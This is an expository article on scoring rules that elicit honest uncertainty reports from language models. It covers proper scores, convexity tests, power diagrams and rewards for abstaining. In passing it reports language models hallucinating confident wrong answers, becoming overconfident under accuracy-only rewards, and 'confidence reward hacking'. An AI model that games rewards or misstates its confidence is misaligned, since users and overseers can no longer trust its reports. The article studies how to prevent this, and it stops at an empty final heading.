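# Which Honest Uncertainty Reports a Scoring Rule Can Elicit from a Model

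## What a scoring rule rewards and what it means to elicit a report

A scoring rule is a function that gives points for a forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists devised the first ones in the middle of the twentieth century to grade forecasts like "70% chance of rain". Developers of language models now use scoring rules as training rewards, hoping that a model will learn to state its confidence along with its answer. Some rules give the most points for an honest statement of uncertainty, while others give more for an exaggerated one. For certain kinds of statement, no rule gives the most points for honesty.

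Suppose someone asks a model whether a certain bridge opened before 1900. The model's belief, written p, is the probability it assigns to each possible outcome given what it knows. Say it gives 0.7 to yes. The model then makes a report, which might be a plain answer, a refusal, a phrase such as "probably" or a number. The outcome is the fact that settles the question, here the bridge's opening date. The scorer never sees the belief, so the score depends only on the report and the outcome. A designer who wants honest reports therefore cannot reward honesty directly and has to elicit them, which means arranging the points so that the honest report scores the most.

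The report that "earns the most" is the one with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by the model's own belief. The theory assumes a forecaster who maximizes that average. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, call such forecasters "homines oeconomici". This is a strong psychological assumption about people, but for a language model it is closer to a description of the aim of its training.

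### Training on checkable answers

Scores mostly affect language models through reinforcement learning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. The model is treated as a policy, a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over texts. Training draws one text, called the sampled response, from that distribution, and a grader gives it a numerical reward. The training algorithm then makes high-reward responses more likely, which raises the expected reward over many questions. If a program can check the answer, as with many mathematics problems, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

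That reward does not account for uncertainty. Suppose a model believes one answer is correct with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. If it gives the answers in those proportions, its average reward is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.7. Training therefore moves all the probability to one answer, and a user who samples the model repeatedly can no longer recover the 0.7 from the frequencies. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on models that choose among fixed options, says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and predicts that the resulting model will be overconfident. The reward also makes guessing score at least as well as admitting ignorance, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes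 hallucinations*.

### Scores for a yes/no event

To reward a stated probability, the designer needs a score that depends on it. Write r for the reported probability of yes, and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The two best-known scores are:

- the Brier score, S(r, y) = −(r − y)²
- the logarithmic score, S(r, y) = ln r if y = 1, and ln(1 − r) if y = 0

Both scores equal zero when the report puts full probability on what happened, and are negative otherwise. The formulas above follow *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which treats a score as a reward to maximize. Much of the literature, including the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), drops the minus signs and treats scores as penalties to minimize.

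With belief p, the expected Brier score of a report r is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report, so the model cannot change it. The second is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. For a belief of 0.7, the honest report has an expected score of −0.21. An exaggerated report of 0.9 lowers the expected score to −0.21 − 0.04 = −0.25, and an overly cautious report of 0.5 lowers it by the same amount.

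The logarithmic score leads to the same best report. Its expectation is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and the slope, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = p. The two scores treat extreme reports differently. A model that reports 1.0 and is wrong loses one point under the Brier score and infinitely many under the logarithmic score.

Now replace the squared error with the plain distance between report and outcome, S(r, y) = −|r − y|. This looks like an equally sensible way to reward closeness to the truth. At a belief of 0.7, however, its expectation is −0.7 + 0.4r, which goes up with every increase in r. The best report is 1.0. The expected scores at that belief compare as follows:

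| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | −0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 | −0.34 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ | −0.30 |

The reason is how a small increase in the report changes the expected score. Under absolute error, raising r by 0.01 adds 0.01 points if the answer is yes and subtracts 0.01 if it is no, whatever the value of r. Because yes is more likely, raising r always improves the expected score. Under squared error, the gain if the answer is yes shrinks as r approaches 1, while the loss if it is no grows, and the expected gain and loss balance exactly at r = p.

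Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, compare the same two rules at a belief of 0.6. Reporting 0.65 raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425 but lowers the expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47. This flaw in absolute error is easy to overlook because the rule can look harmless. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a meteorologist whose pay is proportional to the probability she gave to whatever happened. That probability is one minus her absolute error, so she maximizes her expected pay by announcing 100% whenever her belief is above 50% and 0% whenever it is below.

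Statisticians call a score proper if, whatever the belief, no other report has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if no other report ties with it. The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, while absolute error, as a score for probabilities, is not proper. The zero-one score gives one point if the outcome that the report rated most likely occurs. Gneiting and Raftery list it as proper but not strictly proper. At a belief of 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have the same expected score, so the model has no incentive to choose the honest report over the other two.

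### Properties of a belief

Absolute error is useful for eliciting the median, as Frongillo and Waggoner note in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*. A quantity that equals 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3 has a median of 1, so a report of 1.0 is correct as a median but useless as a probability. Squared error elicits the mean, which here is 0.7, the probability that the quantity equals 1. This is why the Brier score, which uses squared error, works for yes/no events.

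A property, which statisticians also call a functional, is any feature of a belief that one might ask for, such as the median, the mean, a quantile, the most likely answer, or the belief as a whole. A property is elicitable if some scoring rule makes its true value the only best report. Some properties, such as the variance, are not elicitable. A questioner can still get the variance indirectly by eliciting the mean and the mean of the square, then subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the square.

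A good forecaster can look bad when the score doesn't match the property being forecast. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows this with a simulated asset whose value swings widely from day to day. A "statistician", who knew the process, forecast the true mean each day. A "pessimist" said 0.05 every day, and an "optimist" said 5. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. When Gneiting divided each miss by the size of the forecast, the optimist had the lowest average error.

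The statistician's knowledge was sound, but she had reported a mean, and only squared error rewards means. Gneiting then added a forecaster with the same knowledge who chose the best report for each score, such as the median under absolute error. Nobody beat this forecaster on any of the scores. He concludes that whoever requests a forecast must either disclose the score beforehand or name the property they want and use a score that fits it. A developer who trains a model on a score has in effect disclosed it. Training pulls the model's reports toward the property the score elicits, even if the prompt asks for a different one.

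The theory behind these results developed over six decades. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Glenn Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952, and John McCarthy stated the idea of propriety clearly in 1956. In 1971, Leonard Savage made scoring rules a foundation for subjective probability and worked out which scores elicit a mean. Kent Osband extended the question to properties in general in 1985. Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham returned to it in 2008, and Gneiting built on both works to give elicitability its now usual definition.

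### Honest, calibrated and accurate

An honest report matches the model's own belief. Stated probabilities are calibrated if, for example, claims given a 70% probability turn out true 70% of the time. A model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. A model can be honest, calibrated or accurate without being the other two.

If a model believes each of 100 claims about obscure dates with probability 0.9, and reports 0.9 for each, its reports are honest. If only 60 of the claims are true, those reports are also badly calibrated.

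Another model faces 200 claims. It believes half of them with probability 0.95 and the rest with probability 0.45, and 95 of the first hundred and 45 of the second hundred are true. The model nevertheless reports 0.7 for all 200. Since 140 of them are true, the reports are perfectly calibrated, though none of them is honest. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the similar example of a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day. Such forecasts lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of probability on few outcomes. The flat reports do worse than honest ones under a strictly proper score such as the Brier score, where they average −0.21 and the honest reports would average −0.1475.

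Honesty and calibration are distinct from accuracy. A model that predicts heads with 50% confidence on every toss of a fair coin is honest and calibrated, though about half its predictions are wrong. Another model might answer 99 of 100 sums correctly and believe each answer with probability 0.99, but report 60% confidence in all of them, which makes it accurate but neither honest nor calibrated.

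### What an incentive result establishes

A proof that a score is strictly proper identifies the highest-scoring report for any given belief, but it does not show that training will reach that report. *SanSi* offers a small test. Its training reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness minus the probability the model gave to the sampled answer, and on average the resulting updates follow the slope of the Brier score, up to a constant. In three training runs, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency ranged from 0.064 to 0.093. The gap in each run was smaller than after ordinary supervised training, but a model that had reached the best report would have a gap near zero. Rewards that mix a proper score with other terms carry a further risk. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) documents "confidence reward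 hacking" on practical datasets under some designs that combine rewards for correctness and calibration.

The choice among strictly proper scores still matters because training stops short of the optimum. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that these scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and two models report 0.5 and 0.89. The Brier score slightly favors 0.89, while the logarithmic score clearly favors 0.5.

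The proof also doesn't show that the belief is accurate. In the example of the obscure dates, 0.9 was the best report given the model's belief, yet it would average −0.33 on the Brier score, where a report of 0.6 would have averaged −0.24. Training does push the belief itself toward accuracy somewhat, because the rewards depend on real outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that a strictly proper score, averaged over many cases, is at its best only when the reports match the actual distribution of outcomes given the available information. That information limits how accurate the reports can be, so a model that knows only the base rate for a question does best by reporting the base rate. Frongillo and Waggoner therefore treat the incentive to acquire new information as a separate design problem. Better information generally raises the expected score, but perhaps not enough to justify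 the effort of getting it.

### Ways to report uncertainty

The simplest report is a stated probability for a yes/no event. A model has more ways to show its uncertainty when the question is what year a bridge opened. It can abstain by saying that it does not know, hedge in words ("probably 1894"), or attach a number ("1894, 70% confident"). It can also give an interval such as 1885 to 1900, a short list of candidate years, or a full distribution with a probability for every year. These are different reports about the same belief, so designing a score for each is a separate problem.

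A model might also need to distinguish ignorance from chance in its reports. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin can both give heads a probability of 0.5. On a single toss, both have an expected Brier score of −0.25, although only the first has grounds for reporting 0.5.

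## How to test whether a behavior can be elicited at all

Before looking for a score, a designer can check whether one exists. The first step is to write the wanted behavior as a property of the belief, by specifying which report would be honest for every belief p. "Name the most likely answer" is already a property. "Say how spread out the possible costs are" becomes one when the designer picks a measure of spread, such as the variance, and "be suitably humble" becomes one only when someone decides which words fit each belief. A behavior that requires different reports for the same p, such as distinguishing a fair coin from an unfamiliar one, is not a property of p.

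The next step is to group the beliefs that share an honest report. Statisticians call each group a level set. The test then uses mixtures of beliefs, which are weighted averages of the probabilities the beliefs give to each outcome. If two beliefs give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their even mixture gives it 0.7. A set of beliefs is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

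### The convexity condition

If a property is elicitable, all its level sets are convex. Osband proved this in 1985, and Frongillo and Kash's *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) uses it as the starting point for a theory of how much a questioner has to ask for.

The proof takes a few lines. Write S(r, p) for the expected score of report r under belief p. This is an average of scores weighted by the probabilities in p, so it is linear in p. Under the mixture m = λp + (1 − λ)q, where λ is a share between 0 and 1,

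S(r, m) = λS(r, p) + (1 − λ)S(r, q).

Suppose r is the only best report under both p and q. Every other report then has a lower expected score than r under both, and therefore under any weighted average m of the two. So r is also the best report under m.

The argument requires only that the score depend on one report and one outcome, so a single mixture that fails the test rules out every such score. The table applies the test to four properties.

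| Property | Two beliefs with the same value | Shared value | Value at their even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | certainty of 0; certainty of 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Entropy | certainty of 0; certainty of 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the best answer | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2); (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Mean | certainty of 5; 0 or 10 with equal probability | 5 | 5 |

A scoring rule can't elicit the variance by itself. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a model certain of either outcome has variance 0, so the rule must make 0 the best report in both cases. But then 0 is also the best report for a model that thinks the coin is fair, whose variance is 1/4.

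Entropy, −Σ p ln p, another common measure of uncertainty, fails on the same pair of beliefs. It equals an honest forecaster's expected logarithmic score with the sign reversed. The Brier score has a counterpart, p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 but 0.25 at their even mixture. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that every strictly proper score behaves this way. The honest report for a mixture is not the best report for either belief in it, so the expected penalty at the mixture is an average of two penalties, each larger than the one an honest report of that belief would incur. Therefore, no score can elicit a bare statement of "how uncertain I am" on any of these scales.

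No scoring rule can elicit the probability of the model's most likely answer if the model reports that probability without naming the answer. The beliefs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both assign 0.6 to their most likely answer, though the answers differ. Their equal mixture is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A scoring rule that elicited 0.6 for both beliefs would also elicit 0.6 for the mixture, where the honest report is 0.4.

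The mean passes this test because any mixture of two beliefs with a mean of 5 also has a mean of 5. Quantiles pass too, because if two beliefs each put 90% of their probability below 20, so does any mixture of them. Squared error elicits the mean, and an absolute error that penalizes misses on one side more heavily elicits quantiles. For properties that are a single real number, Fissler and Ziegel cite a 2014 result by Steinwart and colleagues that convex level sets are also sufficient under certain regularity conditions, including that the property changes continuously with the belief.

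### Choosing from a finite menu

Many reports are choices from a short menu, such as one of three answers or "unsure". For these, the designer has to allow ties, which are beliefs where two reports are equally good. Suppose "sun" is the right report in one region of beliefs and "rain" is the right report in a neighboring region. Along a straight path from the first region into the second, the expected score of "sun" minus that of "rain" changes steadily from positive to negative, so at some belief it is zero, and the designer has to accept either report there. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) shows that a property with finitely many values and no ties is elicitable only if it has the same value for every belief.

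Lambert and Shoham showed in 2009 that a score exists if and only if the regions of beliefs that share a best report form a power diagram, a method from computational geometry for dividing up space. This result allows ties at the borders between regions.

To picture one, draw a triangle with corners labeled sun, rain and snow. Every point in it is a belief about tomorrow's weather. A corner stands for certainty, the midpoint of the sun–rain side gives those two outcomes one half each, and the center gives all three outcomes one third. Now place one marker, called a site, for each report on the menu, and give each site a number as its weight. Assign every point in the triangle to the site with the smallest value of

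(distance to the site)² − weight.

The resulting regions are a power diagram. If the weights are equal, each point belongs to the region of its nearest site. Raising the weight of one site pushes its borders outward without tilting them. If the sites are the three corners and have equal weights, the three regions meet at the center, and each region contains the points where a particular outcome is most likely. The zero-one score elicits this property, the most likely outcome.

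*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) gives a short proof of the result. For a point x and a site s with weight w, the formula expands to |x|² − 2s·x + |s|² − w. The term |x|² is the same for every site, so it doesn't affect which site has the smallest value. The remaining expression is linear in x, just as an expected score is linear in the belief. Choosing the site with the smallest value is therefore equivalent to choosing the report with the highest expected score. Any table of scores can be converted into sites and weights, and vice versa.

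In practice the designer checks two things. The first is that the borders between regions are flat, which in the triangle means straight. This rules out a plausible instruction: "name the likeliest outcome if your entropy is at most 0.7, and otherwise say 'unsure'". With probabilities listed in the order sun, rain, snow, the beliefs (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3) both have an entropy of 0.61, so the model should say "sun" for either. Their even mixture, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), has an entropy of 0.82, so the model should say "unsure". The border between the two reports is curved, so no score can produce it.

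The differences between scores must also agree where regions meet. Two reports tie on their shared border, so the border determines, up to a positive factor, how much higher one scores than the other under each outcome. For example, in the menu of most likely outcomes, sun and rain are equally probable on the sun–rain border. "Sun" must therefore score higher than "rain" by some amount if the sun shines, lower by the same amount if it rains, and the same if it snows. The other two borders give similar conditions. The differences sun minus rain, rain minus snow and snow minus sun always add up to zero, which here forces the three amounts to be equal. The only scores that work are the zero-one score and versions of it that multiply every score by a positive number or add the same bonus to every report.

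Sometimes the differences cannot agree, so no score elicits the menu, even though every region is convex and every border is straight. For example, a menu could have a small triangular "unsure" region with corners at (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), (0.20, 0.45, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.20, 0.45), with one border running outward from each corner. "Sun" replaces "rain" where the probability of sun exceeds that of rain by 0.1, "rain" replaces "snow" where rain exceeds snow by 0.1, and "snow" replaces "sun" where snow exceeds sun by 0.1. If the sun–rain and rain–snow borders were extended until they crossed, "sun", "rain" and "snow" would all have the same expected score at the crossing, so the extended snow–sun border would have to pass through it too. The three differences in probability would then add up to 0.3, which is impossible because they always add up to zero.

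For larger menus, a computer can do the check. *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation* (Borgwardt and Frongillo, 2017) turns it into a linear program, a standard optimization problem that software solves efficiently. The program searches for one positive factor per border that together make all the score differences consistent. If it finds them, the solution also contains the sites, and the designer can read off a working score from those. Only borders inside the triangle matter, so two regions that would meet outside it impose no condition on each other.

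### When the convexity condition is not enough

Reports with infinitely many possible values can also pass the convexity test and still be impossible to elicit. The standard example is the mode of a continuous quantity, the value at which its probability density is highest. If two beliefs about a bridge's length both peak at 100 meters, so does any mixture of them, so the level sets are convex. But Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score elicits the mode, even if every allowed belief has a density with a single peak.

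A rough argument shows why a scoring rule with bounded scores cannot elicit the mode when beliefs can have two peaks. Suppose a belief peaks at 100 meters, and we add a spike at 200 meters that is taller than the peak but so thin that it holds a millionth of the probability. The mode jumps to 200, but the expected scores hardly change. If the rule elicits the mode, reporting 200 must have a better expected score than reporting 100, however thin the spike becomes at the same height. As the spike's width shrinks to zero, the expected scores approach those for the original belief, so 200 must do at least as well as 100 there too. This is a contradiction, because 100 is the original belief's mode and should be the only best report. Heinrich's theorem covers the harder case of beliefs with a single peak.

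The result does not carry over to questions with a finite list of possible answers. Fissler and Ziegel point out that the zero-one score elicits the mode for these questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), on getting a model to report what it knows, equates an honest answer with the mode and cites Heinrich for the claim that no scoring rule elicits the mode. That claim is too strong for a multiple-choice question, or for a question about which year a bridge opened.

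Worst cases raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer wants the model to report the highest cost it considers possible. Mixing two beliefs with a maximum of 20 gives another belief with a maximum of 20, so the property passes the convexity test. But if a belief with a maximum of 10 is mixed with one with a maximum of 20, the honest report is 20 however small the second belief's share. As that share grows, the expected-score advantage of reporting 20 over 10 rises steadily from negative to positive, so the two reports tie at some share in between. A scoring rule that elicits the maximum cannot allow this tie, because 20 is the only correct report at that share.

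Brehmer and Strokorb turn this into a general test. A property fails if it takes different values at two beliefs and one of those two values at every mixture of the beliefs. Brehmer and Strokorb apply the test to quantities that statisticians use to describe extreme events, such as an index of how slowly the probability of ever larger values declines. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) extends the test to properties that allow several correct reports.

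### Asking for a richer report

A failed test rules out one report, but the questioner may still be able to get the same information by asking for more. The variance, which follows from the mean and the mean of the square, is the simplest case. If the model reports these two as a and b and the quantity turns out to be y, it receives

−(a − y)² − (b − y²)².

Each term is a squared error, so the model gets its best expected score only by reporting both means honestly. If it assigns equal probability to a cost of 0 and a cost of 10, it reports 5 for the mean and 50 for the mean of the square, and the variance is 50 − 5² = 25. The pair passes the convexity test because certainty of 0 and certainty of 10, which both have variance 0, now give different reports, (0, 0) and (10, 100).

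The model can also state the mean and the variance directly, because any reversible recoding of an elicitable report is itself elicitable. Fissler and Ziegel (2015) call this the revelation principle in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*. The scorer converts the stated mean and variance back into a and b and applies the formula above.

Frongillo and Kash found a more general method, which asks for a best action together with its expected payoff. Imagine that a model advises on where to hold a concert. Outdoors, the concert earns 10 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. Indoors, it earns 6 in either case. The model recommends a venue and states the payoff r that it expects there. Once the weather has settled the actual payoff X for that venue, the model receives

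rX − r²/2.

Let m be the payoff the model expects from a venue. If it reports r, its expected score is rm − r²/2, which is highest at r = m, where it equals m²/2. The model therefore does best to report its expected payoff honestly, whichever venue it recommends. It also does best to recommend the venue with the highest expected payoff, because m²/2 grows with m. For example, if the model believes the chance of a dry day is 0.7, the honest report "outdoors, 7" has an expected score of 24.5, compared with 18 for "indoors, 6" and 22.5 for the exaggerated "outdoors, 9".

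This formula works only if expected payoffs are positive. If a venue had an expected loss of 8, recommending it and honestly stating −8 would have an expected score of 32, more than any good recommendation. The general version of the score is g(r) + g′(r)(X − r), where the slope of g is positive and always increasing. Setting g(r) = r²/2 gives the concert formula, while g(r) = eʳ also works for expected losses.

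Several properties that cannot be elicited on their own fit this scheme. If the action is a guess at a number and the payoff is the negative squared error, the best guess is the mean and its expected payoff is minus the variance. If the action is an answer and the payoff is 1 for a correct one, the expected payoff is the probability of being correct, so an answer and its confidence can be elicited as a pair. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) also gives this example. Banks use expected shortfall, the average result in the worst few percent of cases. Fissler and Ziegel proved that it can be elicited together with the quantile that marks off those cases. Their result refuted an earlier conjecture by Frongillo and Kash that elicitable pairs of this kind are generally recodings of numbers that can be elicited separately.

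If no short list of numbers is enough, the model can report its whole distribution. Strictly proper scores exist for distributions, and an honest distribution is enough to calculate every property of the belief.

This approach can require a longer report. Frongillo and Kash define a property's elicitation complexity as the smallest number of reported quantities from which it can be computed. They count only reports that meet a regularity condition, because otherwise a single real number could encode an entire distribution in its digits. The square of the mean fails the convexity test, since certainty of −1 and certainty of 1 both give 1 while their even mixture gives 0, but it still needs only one number because the questioner can elicit the mean and square it. The variance needs two numbers, and so does the probability of the best answer, if the answer itself counts as one of them. With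 ten possible answers, entropy needs nine numbers, as many as the full distribution, and for a continuous quantity no finite list is enough. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves that no finite list of regular reports yields the mode of a continuous quantity either.

A longer report also leaves more room for error. Suppose the true mean is 100 and the true variance is 1, so that the mean of the square is 10,001. If a model gets the mean right but reports 9,991 for the mean of the square, its error is only 0.1%, but the computed variance is −9. Honest reporting is still optimal, but the rule scores the two reported numbers, not the variance that the questioner wants. The problem is worst for extreme events. Brehmer and Strokorb show that a proper score for the full distribution can give almost the same expected value to two forecasts with very different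 tails. An honest report still has the best expected score, but the gain from getting the tails right can be too small to notice.

A different way round is to score one report against several independent outcomes, which changes the linear relationship that the convexity proof relies on.

### Restricting the beliefs

The designer can also keep the simple report and assume that some beliefs never occur. The convexity test covers only beliefs that the model might hold, so if these exclude the pair that fails the test, or its mixture, that pair no longer rules out the report. Fissler and Ziegel note that a score that works for a class of beliefs also works for any smaller class within it, so narrowing the class never stops a property from being elicitable.

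Restricting the allowed beliefs can make the variance elicitable. If every allowed belief has a mean of 5, the variance is the expected value of (y − 5)², so squared error can elicit it like any other mean. A designer can get the same effect by assuming a parametric family, a set of distributions with the same shape that differ only in one or two numbers. In the Poisson family, which is common for counts such as the number of calls in an hour, the variance equals the mean, so asking for the mean is enough. In the normal family (bell curves), the mode, where the density is highest, equals the mean. Squared error therefore elicits the mode as well, although no score can elicit it for single-peaked densities in general.

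Restricting the set of possible beliefs helps less when the report is a full distribution. Frongillo and Kash prove that any score that is proper for a family of distributions extends to one that is proper for all mixtures of that family. Assuming that beliefs are normal, for example, gives the designer no additional proper scores for eliciting the full distribution.

A restriction on what the model can believe may be false, and the designer cannot observe the belief to check. A model that is unsure whether a bridge opened in 1894 or 1984 has a belief with two peaks. If the report format allows only bell curves, the model cannot report this belief honestly, and the best-scoring bell curve may put much of its probability on the years in between.

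When the assumed family doesn't contain the true distribution, the best report also depends on details of the score that would otherwise be harmless. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (Hu and Kash, 2025) studies scores that are weighted sums of several parts. Suppose the format allows only Poisson distributions, but the count has a mean of 4 and a variance of 9, so the mean of its square is 25. If all the weight is on the mean, the best report is the Poisson distribution with a mean and variance of 4. If all the weight is on the mean of the square, the best report has a mean and variance of about 4.52. Intermediate weights give answers in between, so none comes near the true variance of 9. In most of Hu and Kash's simulations, the estimate likewise moved steadily in one direction as a weight increased, and the most accurate setting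 often gave some parts no weight. If the family had contained the true distribution, any positive weights would have led to the same correct answer.

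## Rewarding a model for declining to answer

"I don't know" is one more option on a menu of answers, so the conditions for finite menus apply to it. However, under the usual way of grading language models, abstaining is never the best report, whatever the model believes.

### Accuracy-only grading

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes. If a question has finitely many possible answers and one of them is right, the model must give at least one answer a positive probability. Naming that answer has a positive expected score, which is better than the 0 for abstaining. For example, a model that considers all 365 possible birthdays equally likely has an expected score of 1/365 if it names one.

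*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the 2025 preprint of the same article, describes asking an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times. The instructions were to give a date only if the model knew it, but it gave a different wrong date each time.

Accuracy also distorts comparisons between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the other 63.2%. Accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8.

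Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from popular leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench gives 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors, so "I don't know" may still score below a hallucination. Adding separate hallucination benchmarks may not help much, they argue, because developers choose between models mainly on the headline scores. Better models won't remove the problem either, since some questions, such as when a person with no published birthday was born, will stay unanswerable.

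### Chow's rule

A designer can make abstaining worthwhile by charging for errors. C. K. Chow analyzed this trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. In the form now common for language models, his rule gives:

- 1 point for a correct answer
- 0 points for abstaining
- −t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer

Here t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model believes its answer is correct with probability p, answering has an expected score of

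p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive when p, the chance of being correct, is above the threshold t, and negative when p is below it. Answering is therefore better than abstaining above the threshold, worse below it, and equally good at p = t.

At a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. The penalty rises with the threshold, from 1 at t = 0.5 to 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99.

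The same rule can look quite different on paper. A designer may prefer to pay t for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Subtracting t from each of these rewards and dividing by 1 − t gives back the penalty version. Another version keeps every reward between −1 and 1. At t = 0.75 they compare as follows:

| Version | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Gain from answering at p = 0.6 | Gain from answering at p = 0.8 |
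|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Bounded rewards | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

Kalai and colleagues use the credit version in their experiments because it is easier to explain to a model. If abstaining earns 75% credit, the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the same idea for models that can abstain partway through their reasoning. A special token ends the response, and the model receives a fixed reward of at most 1.

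Chow's rule also rewards a model for naming the answer it considers most likely, because the expected score for answering rises with p. The rule therefore elicits the most likely answer if its probability exceeds t, and an abstention otherwise. The borders between these reports are straight, as a power diagram requires. An abstention at t = 0.75 shows only that no answer has more than a 75% chance of being right, and the best one might have a probability of 0.74 or 0.04. With k possible answers, a threshold below 1/k has no effect, because the most likely answer always has a probability of at least 1/k.

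The threshold applies to each question, which is stricter than requiring the same accuracy overall. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to 80 of its answers and 0.5 to the other 20. If it answers all 100 questions, its expected accuracy is 90%. Chow's rule with t = 0.9 still makes abstaining the best report on the 20 uncertain questions.

The mathematics does not determine the threshold t. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above declining to answer, and declining above a wrong answer, which is consistent with any t strictly between 0 and 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that the model can take the penalty for a wrong answer into account.

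### Other conditions for abstaining

Some errors are worse than others, and a score can allow for this by giving each answer its own threshold. Kalai and colleagues mention overestimating an elevator's capacity on its sign as a serious error. Suppose the elevator holds either 8 or 12 people. The designer could set a threshold of 0.95 for "12" and 0.3 for "8", and score each answer as one minus its threshold if it is right and minus its threshold if it is wrong, so that its expected score is its probability minus its threshold. A model that gives "12" a probability of 0.97 should answer "12", and at 0.9 it should abstain. At 0.6 it should answer "8", with an expected score of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, even though it gives "12" a higher probability. The incentive to name the most likely answer depends on all answers having the same threshold.

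Other plausible conditions for abstaining have no score that elicits them. "Abstain when your entropy is high" fails with three or more possible answers because the border between abstaining and answering is curved, as in the example of sun, rain and snow. It works with two possible answers because entropy then depends only on the probability of the likelier one. Abstaining on a yes/no question when entropy exceeds 0.56 nats is the same as using Chow's rule with t = 0.75.

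A designer might instead want the model to abstain when the probabilities of its two best answers are close, say within 0.2 of each other. The model should then abstain if its beliefs are (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (0.5, 0, 0.5), but it should answer at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), where the best answer leads by 0.25. The condition therefore fails the convexity test. As with entropy, the problem disappears when there are only two answers, because a lead of less than 0.2 then means that the more likely answer has a probability below 0.6.

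"Abstain when the question has no answer" raises a different difficulty. Whether an answer exists is a fact about the world, so the outcome has to record it, as it does in some datasets. Kalai and colleagues cite BBQ, a test of social bias, in which one question describes two people running from an explosion and asks who planted the bomb. The answer key lists "I don't know" as correct because the story doesn't contain enough information to tell.

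With such a label, "this question has no answer" becomes a claim that can be right or wrong, and Chow's rule applies to it as to any other answer. At t = 0.75, a model that gives the claim a probability of 0.8 should make it, while a model that gives it 0.5 should say "I don't know". The two phrases therefore need to be separate response options. If the grader instead marks every response to an unanswerable question wrong except an abstention, the model still learns to abstain, but a user can't tell from the abstention whether the question is flawed or just hard.

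### Training with one fixed penalty

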